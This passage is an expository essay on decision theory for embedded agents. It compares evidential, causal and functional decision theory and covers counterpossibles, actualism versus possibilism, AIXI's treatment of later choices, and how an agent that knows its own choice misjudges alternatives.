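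One reply, the tickle defence, is that the lesion causes smoking by causing a desire to smoke. An agent that notices this desire already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an agent using a version of evidential decision theory built this way smokes. But it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the version of the predictor puzzle in which the agent can't see whether the million dollars is there. Lewis showed that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the twin dilemma, so this agent would presumably defect against its twin and lose the advantage evidential decision theory had there.

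Self-knowledge doesn't help in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000, but only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. Once the owner receives the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites and refusing is proof that there are. An evidential agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays.

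Paying does not affect whether a house has termites. An evidentialist can fairly answer that, among owners who get the letter, those who pay end up richer. But among all owners, including those who never get a letter, those who would pay have termites just as often as those who would refuse, and they sometimes lose an extra $1,000. The second comparison is the relevant one for a designer who is choosing, before any letter arrives, how an agent should respond.

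### Changing the output wherever the program runs

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) keeps causal graphs but adds variables for the outputs of abstract computations, and represents the decision-maker as one of these computations. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and Wei Dai with independently reaching the underlying idea of changing the decision algorithm's output rather than one machine's movement. Functional decision theory develops the same approach. In the graph for the twin dilemma, arrows run from A(x) to both acts, and the agent intervenes on A(x). If A(x) is "cooperate", both machines cooperate and the agent gets 2, while if it is "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1.

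With V for the agent's payoff, E for its expected value and "do" for an intervention, the three theories differ in what stands after the bar:

```
evidential:  take the a with the highest  E[ V | ACT = a ]
causal:      take the a with the highest  E[ V | do(ACT = a) ]
functional:  take the a with the highest  E[ V | do(A(x) = a) ]
```

Functional and evidential agents both cooperate with a twin, but they keep different connections in the model when they suppose another action. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and neither was copied from the other. A functional agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision, and it refuses to pay the blackmailer because the termites don't compute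 it either.

Yudkowsky gives an argument for treating such cases differently that causal theorists can accept. In the twins' case, suppose that somebody will copy the agent tomorrow. If a causal agent binds itself today to cooperate, it causes both copies to cooperate and raises its payoff from 1 to 2, so it would give up anything less than 1 for the chance to do so. The same agent has no reason to bind itself not to smoke, because that has no effect on the lesion. The dilemmas therefore differ in a way that matters by causal standards. But some causal theorists hold that an agent that failed to bind itself should still defect when it has to choose, and the argument doesn't refute them.

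This kind of what-if replaces the agent with an output written over the program's real one. The two machines now give the same output, but it isn't the one their code produces. If A in fact defects on x, then "A(x) = cooperate" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7000". Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the main disadvantage of their approach compared with causal decision theory is that there is no good theory of counterpossibles.

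### Why there is no general rule for what else changes

Some counterpossibles seem to make good sense. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems with easily checked solutions can't be solved quickly. Soares and Fallenstein observe that we can imagine how encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP, and that this would still seem right after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. But once there is a proof, ordinary logic lets us conclude from P = NP both that encryption fails and that it doesn't, just as it did for Goodman's butter. A useful rule would have to allow only the first conclusion, and logic alone doesn't contain such a rule.

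Suppose a program compares 2q with 1 + 2q, finds the second larger, and outputs "defect". If we suppose that it outputs "cooperate" instead, some step must have gone differently, and the rule has to decide which. The last instruction might have returned the wrong word, or 1 + 2q might not be larger than 2q. If the arithmetic is different, every program that compares numbers might behave differently, including the one that counts the payoffs. Suppose the program also has a twin, written in another programming language, with different instructions but the same output on every input. If only the first program's last instruction is different, the supposition doesn't determine whether the twin cooperates too.

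Soares and Fallenstein raise a similar worry about how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in a foreign or deliberately obscured program. They add that looking for exact copies isn't enough. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With a graph that includes this dependence, the scores are:

```
cooperate:  0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
defect:     0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4
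```

At 75% the two acts tie, and below that defecting is better. The designer therefore needs to know how strongly the opponent depends on the agent's output. Some problems state this, but there is no general method for working it out when the opponent relies on a rough mental model of the agent.

In another attempt, which doesn't require drawing the graph, the agent treats the whole world as a program that contains A and searches for proofs of statements such as "if A outputs this action, the payoff is 2". It begins with the best payoff and works down. In the twin dilemma, it finds no proof that an action yields 3, then proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. It doesn't have to locate its copies, since any proof about the payoff must account for them. But Soares and Fallenstein show that the method can go wrong when it assesses some other program. Suppose the actions High, Med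 and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program consists of the single instruction "Low". The search can prove that this program doesn't output Med, so it can also prove "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If it tries Med before High, it reports that Med is the best action.

Experiments can test a causal graph. For example, we can flip a switch to learn whether it controls a lamp. But nobody can change the value of A(x) and watch which other computations change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out dependencies between computations from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They would have liked an operation that makes any chosen logical sentence true in the model and updates everything else, but they don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a correct graph. In the twin dilemma, the scores of 2 and 1 come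 from a graph drawn by someone who knew the machines were copies.

Their defence is that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, even though either that supposition or its denial is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction of its action would change. This defence is reasonable for an agent that hasn't yet worked out A(x), but weaker for one that has. A mathematician who proves a statement can stop asking what would follow from its denial, but an agent that knows its output must still score the alternative.

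### Supposing different code

The agent could avoid the mathematical falsehood by supposing that another program, one that really does cooperate, runs in A's place. But the scores depend on what else would have been different along with the code:

- If someone replaced the code on the agent's machine after the copying, the twin still runs A. The scores are 2q for cooperating and 1 + 2q for defecting.
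- If the programmer wrote a different original before the copying, both machines run the new program. The scores are 2 and 1.
- If two civilisations independently wrote A on opposite sides of the universe, a different history for one leaves the other alone. The scores are 2q and 1 + 2q again, even though the programs are identical.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their own theory in which the agent asks which other decision function would serve it best. They reject it because anyone who predicts the agent is predicting its real function. To keep the prediction accurate, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor treats the real function as if it behaved like the substitute. That brings back the impossible supposition the variant was meant to avoid.

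In what Jessica Taylor calls *policy-dependent source code*, an agent that acted differently would have had, and seen, different code. The past would then have been different too, because the programmers would have written something else. This is consistent with mathematics but not with what actually happened. The programmers had reasons for writing A, and those reasons had causes. In a deterministic world, different code requires a violation of the laws of nature or a different initial state, so Gallow's puzzle arises again at an earlier time.

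It also involves the backward reasoning that would put Jack in a limousine. Suppose an agent has faced the two notes 100 times, and taking the $10 has always been the better choice. A program that takes the $5 after that experience would be very odd, and worlds containing such programs may be odd in other ways. If taking the $5 secretly earns $100 in one in ten of those worlds, the $5 scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, which is more than 10, so the agent takes the $5 because of worlds it has no reason to think it lives in.

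A defender can suppose only the smallest possible change, which is program A with one exception for this input, and keep the notes and the programmers as they are. Taking the $5 then correctly scores 5. But in this what-if the programmers intended to write A and wrote a different program, so the designer has still intervened, but on the code instead of the action.

### Denying that there is a fact

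Under counterfactual nonrealism, which Taylor also described, the agent reasons only from its uncertainty about its own choice. In the twin dilemma, it can work out that it gets 2 if A(x) is "cooperate" and 1 if A(x) is "defect", because the machines are copies. It picks the action with the higher guaranteed payoff, so it cooperates. If it hasn't realised that the other machine is a copy, cooperating guarantees only 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so it defects.

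This approach needs only the agent's incomplete description of itself, with no stand-in. The agent's beliefs are consistent as long as that description stays incomplete. However, it is hard to judge a choice once somebody knows A(x). Suppose A defects and the twins get 1 each. An engineer who has read the code would like to say that the agent would have got 2 by cooperating, but on this view there is no such fact.

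The engineer can instead compare two programs. One that cooperates with its copy gets 2, and one that defects against its copy gets 1. Anyone can check this by running a pair of each, without supposing anything false. This is enough to decide which program to build, but the program still needs a way to score its options when it runs. Taylor came to prefer policy-dependent source code, partly because it helps observers with different amounts of knowledge agree on what an agent could have done.

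A designer can also accept nonrealism and still use interventions. Yudkowsky and Soares treat their altered models as tools, and Schwarz treats the uncaused act as a fiction, so neither needs a separate set of facts about rejected actions. The designer must then judge a what-if by whether agents that rely on it do well. An intervention on the agent's own act passes that test in the case of a table with two notes but fails it when there is a twin in the next room, at least for anyone who counts 2 as doing better than 1.

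### The methods side by side

The scores are for the twin dilemma, with q as the probability that the twin cooperates.

| Method | In the agent's place | What stays inconsistent | Cooperate | Defect | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the agent's own act (causal) | An act set by hand | One machine departs from a program that its twin obeys | 2q | 1 + 2q | Both twins end up with 1 | The agent can't influence the twin |
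| Condition on the act (evidential) | The agent as its beliefs describe it | One of the two outputs is impossible, but the agent doesn't know which | 2 | 1 | The agent pays to receive good news | Among those who get the letter, payers end up richer |
| Change the program's output everywhere (timeless, functional) | An output written over the real one | The output contradicts the code | 2 | 1 | No rule determines what else changes | People already reason well about unproved mathematics |
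| Suppose different code | Another program | The code doesn't fit the history that produced it | 2 or 2q | 1 or 1 + 2q | Worlds with different code may be strange in other ways | Make the smallest possible change to the code |
| Deny that there is a fact (nonrealism) | An incomplete description of the agent | Nothing, until the agent learns its choice | 2 | 1 | Nobody can say that the agent chose wrongly | Compare programs by running them |

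## What to assume about the agent's later choices

The exclusion proof applies only to the moment of choice. The agent's later self is the same program run on a new input, x′, so the designer can include it in the what-if for a rejected action. To decide whether to include it, the designer must settle how the later self acts and what it believes about how it reached that point.

### A professor who won't write the review

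Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off, even though nothing would stop him from doing it. The book would then get a very late review or none at all, which is the worst outcome.

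Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing is worth 0. A designer who has to score "accept" can treat the later choice in three ways:

- *Assume the best later choice.* Accepting scores 10, so the professor accepts, doesn't write, and ends up with 0.
- *Predict the actual later choice.* Accepting scores 0, so he declines and gets 6.
- *Hold to a plan.* He adopts the plan "accept, then write", and the what-if assumes that he follows it. Accepting scores 10, which is accurate only if something makes him stick to the plan.

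If the designer isn't sure what the professor would do, they can assign a probability p that he writes. Accepting then scores 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p, which is more than 6 only if p is more than 0.6.

### Actualists and possibilists

Moral philosophers disagree about what Procrastinate ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines possibilism as the view that an agent ought to perform an act if and only if it is part of the best series of acts the agent can perform over its life. Actualism, roughly, compares what would in fact happen if the agent performed each act. Possibilists therefore think Procrastinate ought to accept, while actualists think he ought to decline.

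Both sides can agree that the professor is able to accept and write, because "able" has more than one sense. Holly Smith, who published the original version of the case as Holly Goldman, distinguished two. In the weaker sense, an agent can perform a sequence of acts if it can perform the first act, could then perform the next, and so on. In the stronger sense, an agent can perform a later act only if wanting now to perform it would lead the agent to do so when the time came. If no intention the professor forms today would get him to write, he has only the weaker ability. Smith came to think it pointless to assess sequences that an agent can perform only in the weaker sense, since the agent can't make practical use of advice to perform them.

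The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster. Suppose an unwritten review is worth −1,000 instead of 0. Under possibilism, the professor should still accept, even though accepting has the higher expected value only if the chance that he writes the review is above 99.6%. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write. This reply may answer the objection to possibilism as a moral theory, but a designer who knows that the professor won't write needs the conditional advice.

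Actualists also point out that a friend who knew the professor's habits should tell him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman answers that giving advice is itself an act, and that the best advice may be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't say "turn right". This separates what the professor ought to do from what it is useful to tell him. A what-if, like the friend's advice, has a practical purpose, so Feldman's reply gives the designer little reason to score accepting at 10.

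In a case about self-interest, actualism seems even more natural. Christopher Woodard imagines a nervous flyer who would do best to buy a plane ticket and board, but who wouldn't board if he bought the ticket. It is hard to believe that he should buy a ticket he won't use. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, answers that boarding is under the flyer's control, so he should buy the ticket and board.

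Possibilists object that actualism excuses people too easily, because the professor escapes a duty by being disposed to neglect it. Actualism can also give him duties that he can't fulfil together. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter separate how to value an option from which options to compare. If the professor compares "accept" with "decline", he ought to decline, but if he compares whole courses of action, he ought to accept and write.

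Jackson and Pargetter deny that this makes it impossible for him to do everything he ought. As quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they reply that if he accepted and wrote, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, and he would have no duty to decline. For a program, this amounts to supposing a different output on x′. A program should accept if it would write after accepting, and decline otherwise. A designer who can still change the later behaviour should build the program that writes, since it gets 10. If the program is already fixed not to write, the score for accepting should be 0.

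An agent can predict its later choices without also predicting its present one. In another of Smith's cases, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally. If she changes lanes, she'll disrupt traffic less by accelerating. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she'll hit the truck. It would be best to do neither. Critics of actualism find it odd to advise her to accelerate because she is going to change lanes, when both are up to her now. A program can avoid this by treating speed and lane as parts of one output and scoring all four combinations. The professor's case is different because accepting and writing are outputs of separate runs, one today and one later.

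### Using a probability

The 0.6 threshold comes from the values of the three outcomes:

```
accept if  p > (middle − worst) / (best − worst)
```

If declining is worth 9, the threshold rises to 0.9, and if it is worth 1, the threshold falls to 0.1. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman use variations like these to explain why each side of the debate seems right in some cases. Their example is a doctor whose patient needs two injections and would be harmed by getting only the first. Most people's judgment favours actualism when the patient has little to gain from the cure and a lot to lose from a single injection, and possibilism when there is a lot to gain and little to lose. A doctor with an even chance of giving the second injection should start the treatment only in the case with a lot to gain.

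Cohen and Timmerman argue that a free act requires an open future, so beforehand there is no truth about what the doctor would freely do, only a chance between 0 and 1. This argument doesn't apply to a deterministic program, whose output on x′ is already settled. But a programmer who hasn't worked out that output can still use the formula, treating p as a degree of belief.

### When a plan holds

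An ordinary argmax program runs its loop again at every step, so it follows an earlier plan only if that plan still scores highest. For it to keep to a plan it would otherwise drop, the designer has to add an instruction to do so, or something outside the program has to change the later scores.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example of the second method. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent foresees that it would otherwise take both, so it signs. The fine is larger than the $1,000 it would gain from the second box, so it then takes only one box, and with a reliable predictor it ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it doesn't need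 the contract.

An agent that always maximises can still fail to follow its own plans. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth $1 on the first day and gains $1 every day, and the agent counts only what it gets today or tomorrow. On the first day, it prefers $2 tomorrow to $1 now, so it waits. On the second day, it prefers $3 tomorrow to $2 now, so it waits again, and it never drinks the wine. Each day, its what-if for waiting wrongly assumes that it will drink the next day. If the agent instead counts everything up to the fifth day and nothing after, it plans to drink on the fifth day and does. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that an agent's plans stay consistent over time if its horizon ends at a fixed step, but not if the horizon moves forward with the agent.

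### AIXI and the best later choices

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical learner, assumes the best later choices at every step. At step t, it outputs an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which includes a reward r_t. Its world model ξ is a weighted sum over a class M of environments:

```
ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ       (sum over every environment μ in M)
```

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments get more weight. If m is the last step that counts, AIXI chooses its action by nested maximisation:

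```
a_t = argmax Σ   max   Σ   ...  max  Σ   (r_t + ... + r_m) × ξ(e_t...e_m | past, a_t...a_m)
       a_t  e_t  a_t+1 e_t+1    a_m  e_m
```

The calculation starts with the innermost "max" and sum. For every possible history before step m, it finds which final action has the highest expected reward. It then uses those results to find the best action at step m − 1, and so on back to the present. Each "max" is a choice the agent makes at a later step, and each sum averages over what it might observe before that choice.

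In Procrastinate's case, the inner maximum compares 10 with 0 and returns 10. The outer argmax compares this with 6, so AIXI accepts. It then writes the review, because at the next step it does the same kind of maximisation with the same final step. For AIXI, assuming the best later choice and predicting the actual one give the same answer. ("Best" here means best according to the beliefs AIXI will have after further observations, which may be wrong.)

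This agreement depends on the program surviving intact. If a fault in the hardware will make the later self ignore the review, the nested maximum still returns 10, unless the world model represents the fault as something that interferes with AIXI's actions from outside. AIXI is a dualist agent, so its model has no place for a change to AIXI itself. (Some variants predict their own actions instead of maximising over them, and they belong with world models that include the agent.)

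### Later choices as evidence

A later choice can also matter as evidence. Everitt and colleagues study an agent inside its environment, where a hidden state can affect both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent's world model includes probabilities for its own actions, so those actions can tell it something about the hidden state. They find two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a series of choices. When predicting the next percept e, the agent can condition on its next action alone, or on that action together with its whole future policy π:

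```
next action only:   P( e | past, a )
whole policy:       P( e | past, a, all later actions follow π )
```

In the paper's main example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of kittens, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions on its whole policy concludes that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action doesn't use this evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

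A simpler case shows the difference. Half of all people have an infection that will make them lose 10 tonight unless they pay a doctor 4 today. Infected people order coffee 80% of the time and tea otherwise, while healthy people do the reverse. The agent prefers tea and will order it tomorrow. If it conditions only on today's action, its expected loss from staying home is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than the doctor's fee, so it sees the doctor. If it also conditions on tomorrow's tea, the chance of infection falls to 0.2 and the expected loss to 2, so it stays home.

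Ordering tea tomorrow won't cure anyone tonight. A defender of the whole-policy rule can say that the agent already knows it will order tea and should use that knowledge. But then the agent's knowledge oddly conflicts with its world model, which still gives coffee a 50% chance. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch. They require the model to give every action a nonzero probability, so that the agent can condition on any action, even though its actual policy is deterministic.

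An agent using the whole-policy rule can't believe whatever it likes. Everitt and colleagues argue that it usually can't make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains, because the rule allows only policies the later self would follow, and once it was raining, the agent would have better things to do. The choice between rules makes no difference to causal agents, because an intervention on a later action gives no evidence about earlier events.

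### What a later self may conclude from its own act

A later self acts on its beliefs, and it might believe that its earlier act was the best one available. Drescher raised a problem about this, which Yudkowsky and Wei Dai then discussed online. Suppose an agent can take one of seven actions, where the first pays $1, the second pays $2, and so on up to $7. Like the professor who wondered about slashing his own tires, the agent might reason that it picks the best action, so if it took the sixth, the sixth must pay at least $7.

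Dai replied that his decision procedure doesn't make this inference. It replaces the agent with the instruction "return the sixth action" and calculates a payoff of $6. Yudkowsky thought a designer needs a rule about which inferences to allow, because this one is sometimes sound. If the agent lost its memory and a trustworthy person told it that it had taken the sixth action, it should conclude that the sixth had looked best. His analogy was that if we learned Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that somebody else did, but if we only suppose that Oswald hadn't shot him, we don't conclude that somebody else would have.

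Dai then pointed out that the assumption can help the agent predict what follows from an action. If a very similar agent is about to face the same decision, the what-if for the sixth action should predict that the other agent also takes the sixth. The program can discard the assumption after making the prediction and before scoring the result. Another participant suggested keeping the simulated agent's beliefs separate from the real agent's, just as you can simulate a sheet of paper with "1 + 1 = 3" written on it without coming to believe it. Yudkowsky accepted this as one possible approach but wanted an exact rule for what the real agent may infer from the simulation.

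Separating the two sets of beliefs keeps the false conclusion out of SCORE, but the designer still has to decide what the simulated agent believes. That decision matters when the simulated agent has another choice to make.

### An agent that forgets its signal

Suppose the world is Good or Bad with equal probability, and the agent sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. It then goes Left, which pays 0, or Right, which pays 1 and leads to an optional bet. The bet wins 10 in the Good world and loses 10 in the Bad one. When it decides whether to bet, the agent has forgotten the signal and remembers only which way it went.

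Suppose the agent's policy is to go Right only after a "Good" signal. A later self that remembers going Right can infer that the signal was "Good". It then believes that the world is Good with probability 0.8, so the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and it bets. The present self knows what the signal was, so it uses its own probabilities to value that bet:

```
Right after "Good":   1 + (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) =  7
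Right after "Bad":    1 + (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10) = −5
```

Left scores 0, so the agent goes Right after "Good" and Left after "Bad". The later self assumed this policy, so the policy is self-consistent.

Now suppose the designer gives the later self the present self's beliefs. In the what-if for going Right after "Bad", the later self thinks the world is Good with probability only 0.2 and declines the bet. Right then scores 1 instead of −5, so the agent goes Right. The agent also goes Right after "Good", where the later self in the what-if still bets and scores 7.

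These what-ifs can't both be accurate. The later self has the same input in both cases, "I went Right", so a deterministic program can't bet after one signal and decline after the other. The what-ifs average (7 + 1) / 2 = 4 over the two signals, which is what an agent that remembered its signal would get. An agent that forgets can get at most (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5, by going Right only after "Good" and then betting.

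If the agent goes Right after both signals, its later self learns nothing from having gone Right. The bet is therefore worth 0, so the later self can bet or decline. If it bets, going Right after "Bad" scores −5, and the agent should have gone Left. If it declines, going Right scores 1 after either signal, so always going Right is also self-consistent. But this policy scores only 1 on average, and the what-if that gave a score of 7 after "Good" was still wrong. So self-consistency rules out some policies but doesn't always identify the best one.

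In the what-if for going Right after "Bad", the later self should therefore falsely conclude from its act that the signal was "Good", because the real program would conclude that in the same position. The present self uses the later self's belief to predict the bet, but scores the bet using its own belief that the signal was "Bad". This supports Dai's point that a what-if can use an assumption for prediction and drop it for scoring.

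### Acts the agent wouldn't have taken

An agent with a better memory would be harder to mislead. Suppose it remembers seeing a $5 note and a $10 note and taking the $5, but can work out from its own program that it would have taken the $10. This is an off-policy history, one that contains an action the agent would not take under its policy. The agent gives this history probability zero, so it can't update on it in the usual way, and the designer has to decide how the agent should interpret it.

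Cole Wyeth examines two ways to extend AIXI to such histories. The usual extension accepts the recorded actions and does what is best from then on. Wyeth compares this to a player who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's choice of bad moves.

In the other extension, AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It goes through its percepts in order, works out what it would have done at each step, and treats those as its past actions. Suppose engineers stimulate its hardware so that it takes the $5 when its program chose the $10. With the usual extension, AIXI sees only that taking the $5 gave it $5. If it recalculates its actions, it finds that it chose the $10 and got $5, so it can learn that the stimulation interferes with its choices.

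Wyeth proves a theorem about the recalculating version. Let f describe the interference, by giving the probability of each actual action when AIXI intends a certain action. Let μ be an environment, and let μ_f be the same environment with the interference built in as part of the outside world. Then:

```
value of recalculating AIXI in μ, with interference f
    = value of ordinary AIXI in μ_f, without interference
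```

The two agents have the same probability of receiving any series of percepts, so they expect the same reward. The recalculating version treats tampering with its hardware as part of the environment, which it can learn about. Wyeth hopes this answers an old worry that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head because it can't represent itself as a physical object. If engineers first tampered with the agent harmlessly, it could learn how damage affects its actions and predict that an anvil would stop them permanently. The theorem doesn't prove that the agent would learn this. AIXI isn't computable, so Wyeth's argument assumes that somebody has built a very good approximation to it, and he doesn't claim to solve every problem of embedded agents.

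Recalculation suits real interference better than it suits what-ifs, where the designer sets the action and nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose a later self pays $6 to have its hardware inspected whenever it finds itself holding a banknote it didn't intend to take. If the agent's policy is to take the $5, the what-if for the $10 scores 10 − 6 = 4, which is less than 5, so the agent keeps taking the $5. AIXI avoids this problem because its definition compares whole policies, and an agent whose policy is to take the $10 doesn't pay for an inspection. But an ordinary argmax loop can get stuck on the $5, so its what-ifs should use a later self that accepts the recorded action.

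### Treating a deviation as a slip

In 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed another way to deal with unexpected moves. He supposed that players' hands tremble, so that at every decision there is a small chance of making any available move by mistake. He then asked which strategies remain best as this chance shrinks to zero. The mistakes are independent, as if a separate person made each decision. A player who sees a wrong move can therefore treat it as an accident and expect sensible play afterwards.

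Allowing for slips barely changes the earlier result in the signal case. Suppose the agent slips 1% of the time, so it sometimes goes Right after "Bad". A later self that remembers going Right is then 99% sure the signal was "Good", and gives the Good world a probability of 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794. The bet is still worth about 5.9 to it, so it bets.

Slips matter more when the agent would never go Right on purpose. Suppose the payoff for going Right is −8 instead of 1. Even after "Good", Right scores −8 + 6 = −2, so the agent always means to go Left. If it later finds that it went Right, it must have slipped, and its belief about the world depends on how likely slips are after each signal. If they are equally likely after both signals, the Good world has probability 0.5 and the bet is worth 0. If they are three times as likely after "Good", the probability is 0.65 and the bet is worth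 3. The designer therefore has to specify the relative rates of slips after the two signals, even if both rates are tiny.

Treating a deviation as a slip also assumes that it doesn't predict further mistakes. This is reasonable when someone presses the wrong button once, but it would be a poor assumption about a professor who has agreed to write ten reviews and written none.

### Expecting a less competent later self

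An agent can also make the opposite mistake and expect its later choices to be worse than they will be. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show how this can happen when a model trained to predict other agents' behaviour is used to choose actions. They call the problem "predictor-policy incoherence".

Their example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Picking three diamonds earns a reward of 1. Starting with a heart earns the same reward half the time, whatever the player picks next, and everything else earns nothing. The best strategy is therefore to pick diamonds throughout. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. One player in eight picks three diamonds and wins, while one in four starts with a heart and wins, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. Someone who uses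 the model to predict what a winner would do, and follows the prediction, will also start with a heart two thirds of the time.

The model predicted its random players correctly, since most who started with a diamond later made a mistake. But an agent that used the model's predictions of winners would not make that mistake, because every winner who started with a diamond picked two more. The agent avoids diamonds because its estimate assumes that it will later choose as the random players did.

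The remedy is to train the model on the agent's own games. After one round of training, starting with a diamond always wins and starting with a heart still wins half the time. Among the new winners, the odds of having started with a diamond are therefore twice what they were:

| Rounds of retraining | Chance of starting with a diamond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4/5 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any game with a fixed number of steps, finitely many states and actions, and a single win-or-lose reward at the end. The proof assumes that the original policy gives every action some chance. This condition, which resembles Selten's trembles, is needed because a model can't learn what follows from an action nobody ever takes.

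They also tested the remedy on noughts and crosses. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, had it play as a winner would against a random opponent, and retrained it on the results. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds, counting a draw as half a win. But their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it means the better scores aren't clear evidence that the model had become more coherent.

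The same paper discusses a related error about the past, which earlier researchers had called an "auto-suggestive delusion". A model learns from traders who know whether a share is about to rise, but it has no access to their information. In its training data, every purchase leads to a profit, so when the model chooses to buy, it treats its own purchase as evidence that the share will rise. This is a mistake, because its purchase doesn't depend on what the traders knew. The later self in the signal case makes a similar inference, which is sound as long as the program actually chooses according to the signal.

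The experiments used only small artificial games. In 2024, Douglas and colleagues named full-sized language models as the next step, but no direct follow-up seems to have appeared. So it is uncertain how much of this error remains in language models that have been trained further on their own outputs.

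## How an agent that knows its own choice misjudges the alternatives

An agent can misjudge an action because it expects to choose badly afterwards, or because it already knows that it won't take the action. An embedded agent can easily know its choice in advance. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and A(x) = a* is a logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code is certain of its choice before it compares any actions. *Embedded Agency* adds that reasoners with ordinary limits may run into the same problem.

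An agent that knows its own choice can take the $5 note instead of the $10 note without making any mistake in logic or probability, which is why the two-note choice is known as a problem.

### Dividing zero by zero

An evidential agent scores an action by conditioning on it. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the calculation is:

```
P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0 / 0
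```

This has no value, so the program either stops with an error or returns whatever its programmer chose as a default.

The designer can avoid the division by letting the agent store conditional probabilities directly. Let y be the value it expects if it takes the $10. The rules of probability require y to fit the agent's overall expectation:

```
overall expectation = P(takes $5) × 5 + P(takes $10) × y
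                    = 1 × 5 + 0 × y
                    = 5
```

This is true whether y is 10, 0 or a million. The same gap appears in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that answers questions instead of pursuing goals. If someone asks the system about a scenario that contradicts its data, any probabilities it gives could appear valid.

The agent's choice does rule out some values of y. If y is more than 5, argmax returns "take the $10", and the agent was wrong to be certain that it wouldn't. If y is less than 5, the agent takes the $5, as it expected. So an agent that overrates a rejected action tends to try it and correct the error, but an agent that underrates one may never try it, and the error can last forever.

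Ordinary ignorance can have the same effect. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the $10 note is worthless. It expects 0.1 × $10 = $1 from that note, so it takes the $5 note. It gets $5 whether or not the $10 note is good, so even after a thousand rounds it has learned nothing about the $10 note and still thinks there is a 90% chance that it is worthless. But this agent could inspect the note or watch somebody else spend one. That needn't help an agent that is certain of its own choice. Such an agent may learn that the note is genuine and that everyone else who takes it gets $10, and still expect $0 if it takes the note itself, because the rules of probability don't connect that expectation to anything it has learned.

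People often reply that no agent can be completely certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Any positive probability makes the division possible, but the result can still be a bad guide, as it was for the agent that took its best action only when cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the hardware fails once in a thousand choices. The agent then takes the note its program didn't pick, and the repair costs $8. The scores depend on what the program outputs:

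| Program's output | Score for the $5 | Score for the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 | 5 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Take the $10 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 10 |

Each output is the best one according to its own row, so an agent that starts out taking the $5 will keep taking it. Experience even supports its low score for the $10, because about once in a thousand rounds it does take the $10 and ends up with $2 after paying for the repair.

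These examples don't prove that every learner that predicts its own actions gets stuck. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers versions of AIXI that predict their own actions the same way they predict observations, and notes that researchers usually assume, without proof, that the most direct version fails.

### An agent that acts on proofs

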